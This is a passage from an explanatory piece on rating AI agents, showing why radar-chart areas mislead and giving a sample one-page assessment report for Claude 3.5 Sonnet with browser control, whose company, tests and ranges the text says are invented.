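The area of a profile's shape on a four-axis radar chart is ½(a + c)(b + d), where a and c are the levels on one pair of opposite axes and b and d are the levels on the other pair. AlphaGo's levels are 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. If autonomy is opposite goal complexity, the area is ½ × 5 × 2 = 5. If autonomy is opposite efficacy or generality, the area is ½ × 4 × 3 = 6, which is 20 percent larger for the same profile.

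The order of the axes can reverse a ranking by area. Suppose one agent has a 4 for autonomy and goal complexity and a 1 for the other two dimensions. Its area is 8 if the two 4s are on opposite axes and 12.5 if they are on adjacent ones. An agent with a 3 for autonomy and a 2 for everything else has an area of 10 in any order, so it can look larger or smaller than the first.

Area also exaggerates differences. Waymo's levels add up to twice AlphaGo's, but its area of 24 is four or almost five times as large. Because the formula multiplies levels, it can also hide extremes. An agent with a 5 for autonomy and zero for everything else appears as a line with no area.

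A chart with one row per dimension and a dot marking the system's level in each row avoids these problems because it has no shape to compare. A bar through each dot can show the range of levels that graders consider plausible. If only two dimensions matter for a decision, a scatter plot like Anthropic's chart of risk against autonomy also works well.

### A one-page report

The example below uses Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. The company, its tests and the ranges in brackets are invented.

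| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and date | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with browser control, assessed in May 2025 |
| Deployment | research and email assistant for 40 employees, with no payment tools |
| Gates | **Triggered:** it reads untrusted web pages, can see private email and can send messages, so a person must approve everything it sends. **Not triggered:** unsupervised payments |
| Autonomy | 3 (3–4). It works through long tasks alone, but employees approve what it sends. They stopped 44 of 50 harmful test messages. |
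| Efficacy | 3 (2–3). It acts mostly through employees but can change files directly. |
| Goal complexity | 4 (3–4). It completed 17 of 20 test tasks that required balancing several subgoals. |
| Generality | 3 (3). It handles writing, analysis and the use of other software. |
| Average level | 3.25 with equal weights, or 3.2 to 3.4 if one dimension gets 40% of the weight and the others 20% each. Including the uncertainty in the levels, 2.6 to 3.6 |
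| No evidence found | how it behaves in sessions longer than a day, or when it works with other agents |
| New assessment needed | after a new model, tool or data source, a change in who approves its messages, use by customers, or any incident, and in any case after six months |

The gates come before the levels so that a reader with only a minute sees them first. The average comes later because it treats all steps between levels as equal, and nobody has shown that they are equal. The company could also report the system's rank among the company's other agents, with a range of ranks.

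In this example, changing the weights moves the average by only 0.2, while the doubtful levels can move it by 0.75 even with equal weights, so the company would learn more from testing the agent further than from debating the weights. The average is also a poor guide to what the agent is allowed to do. If employees stopped approving its messages, its autonomy would rise to 4 and its average to only 3.5, but under the first gate the company would have to switch the agent off.
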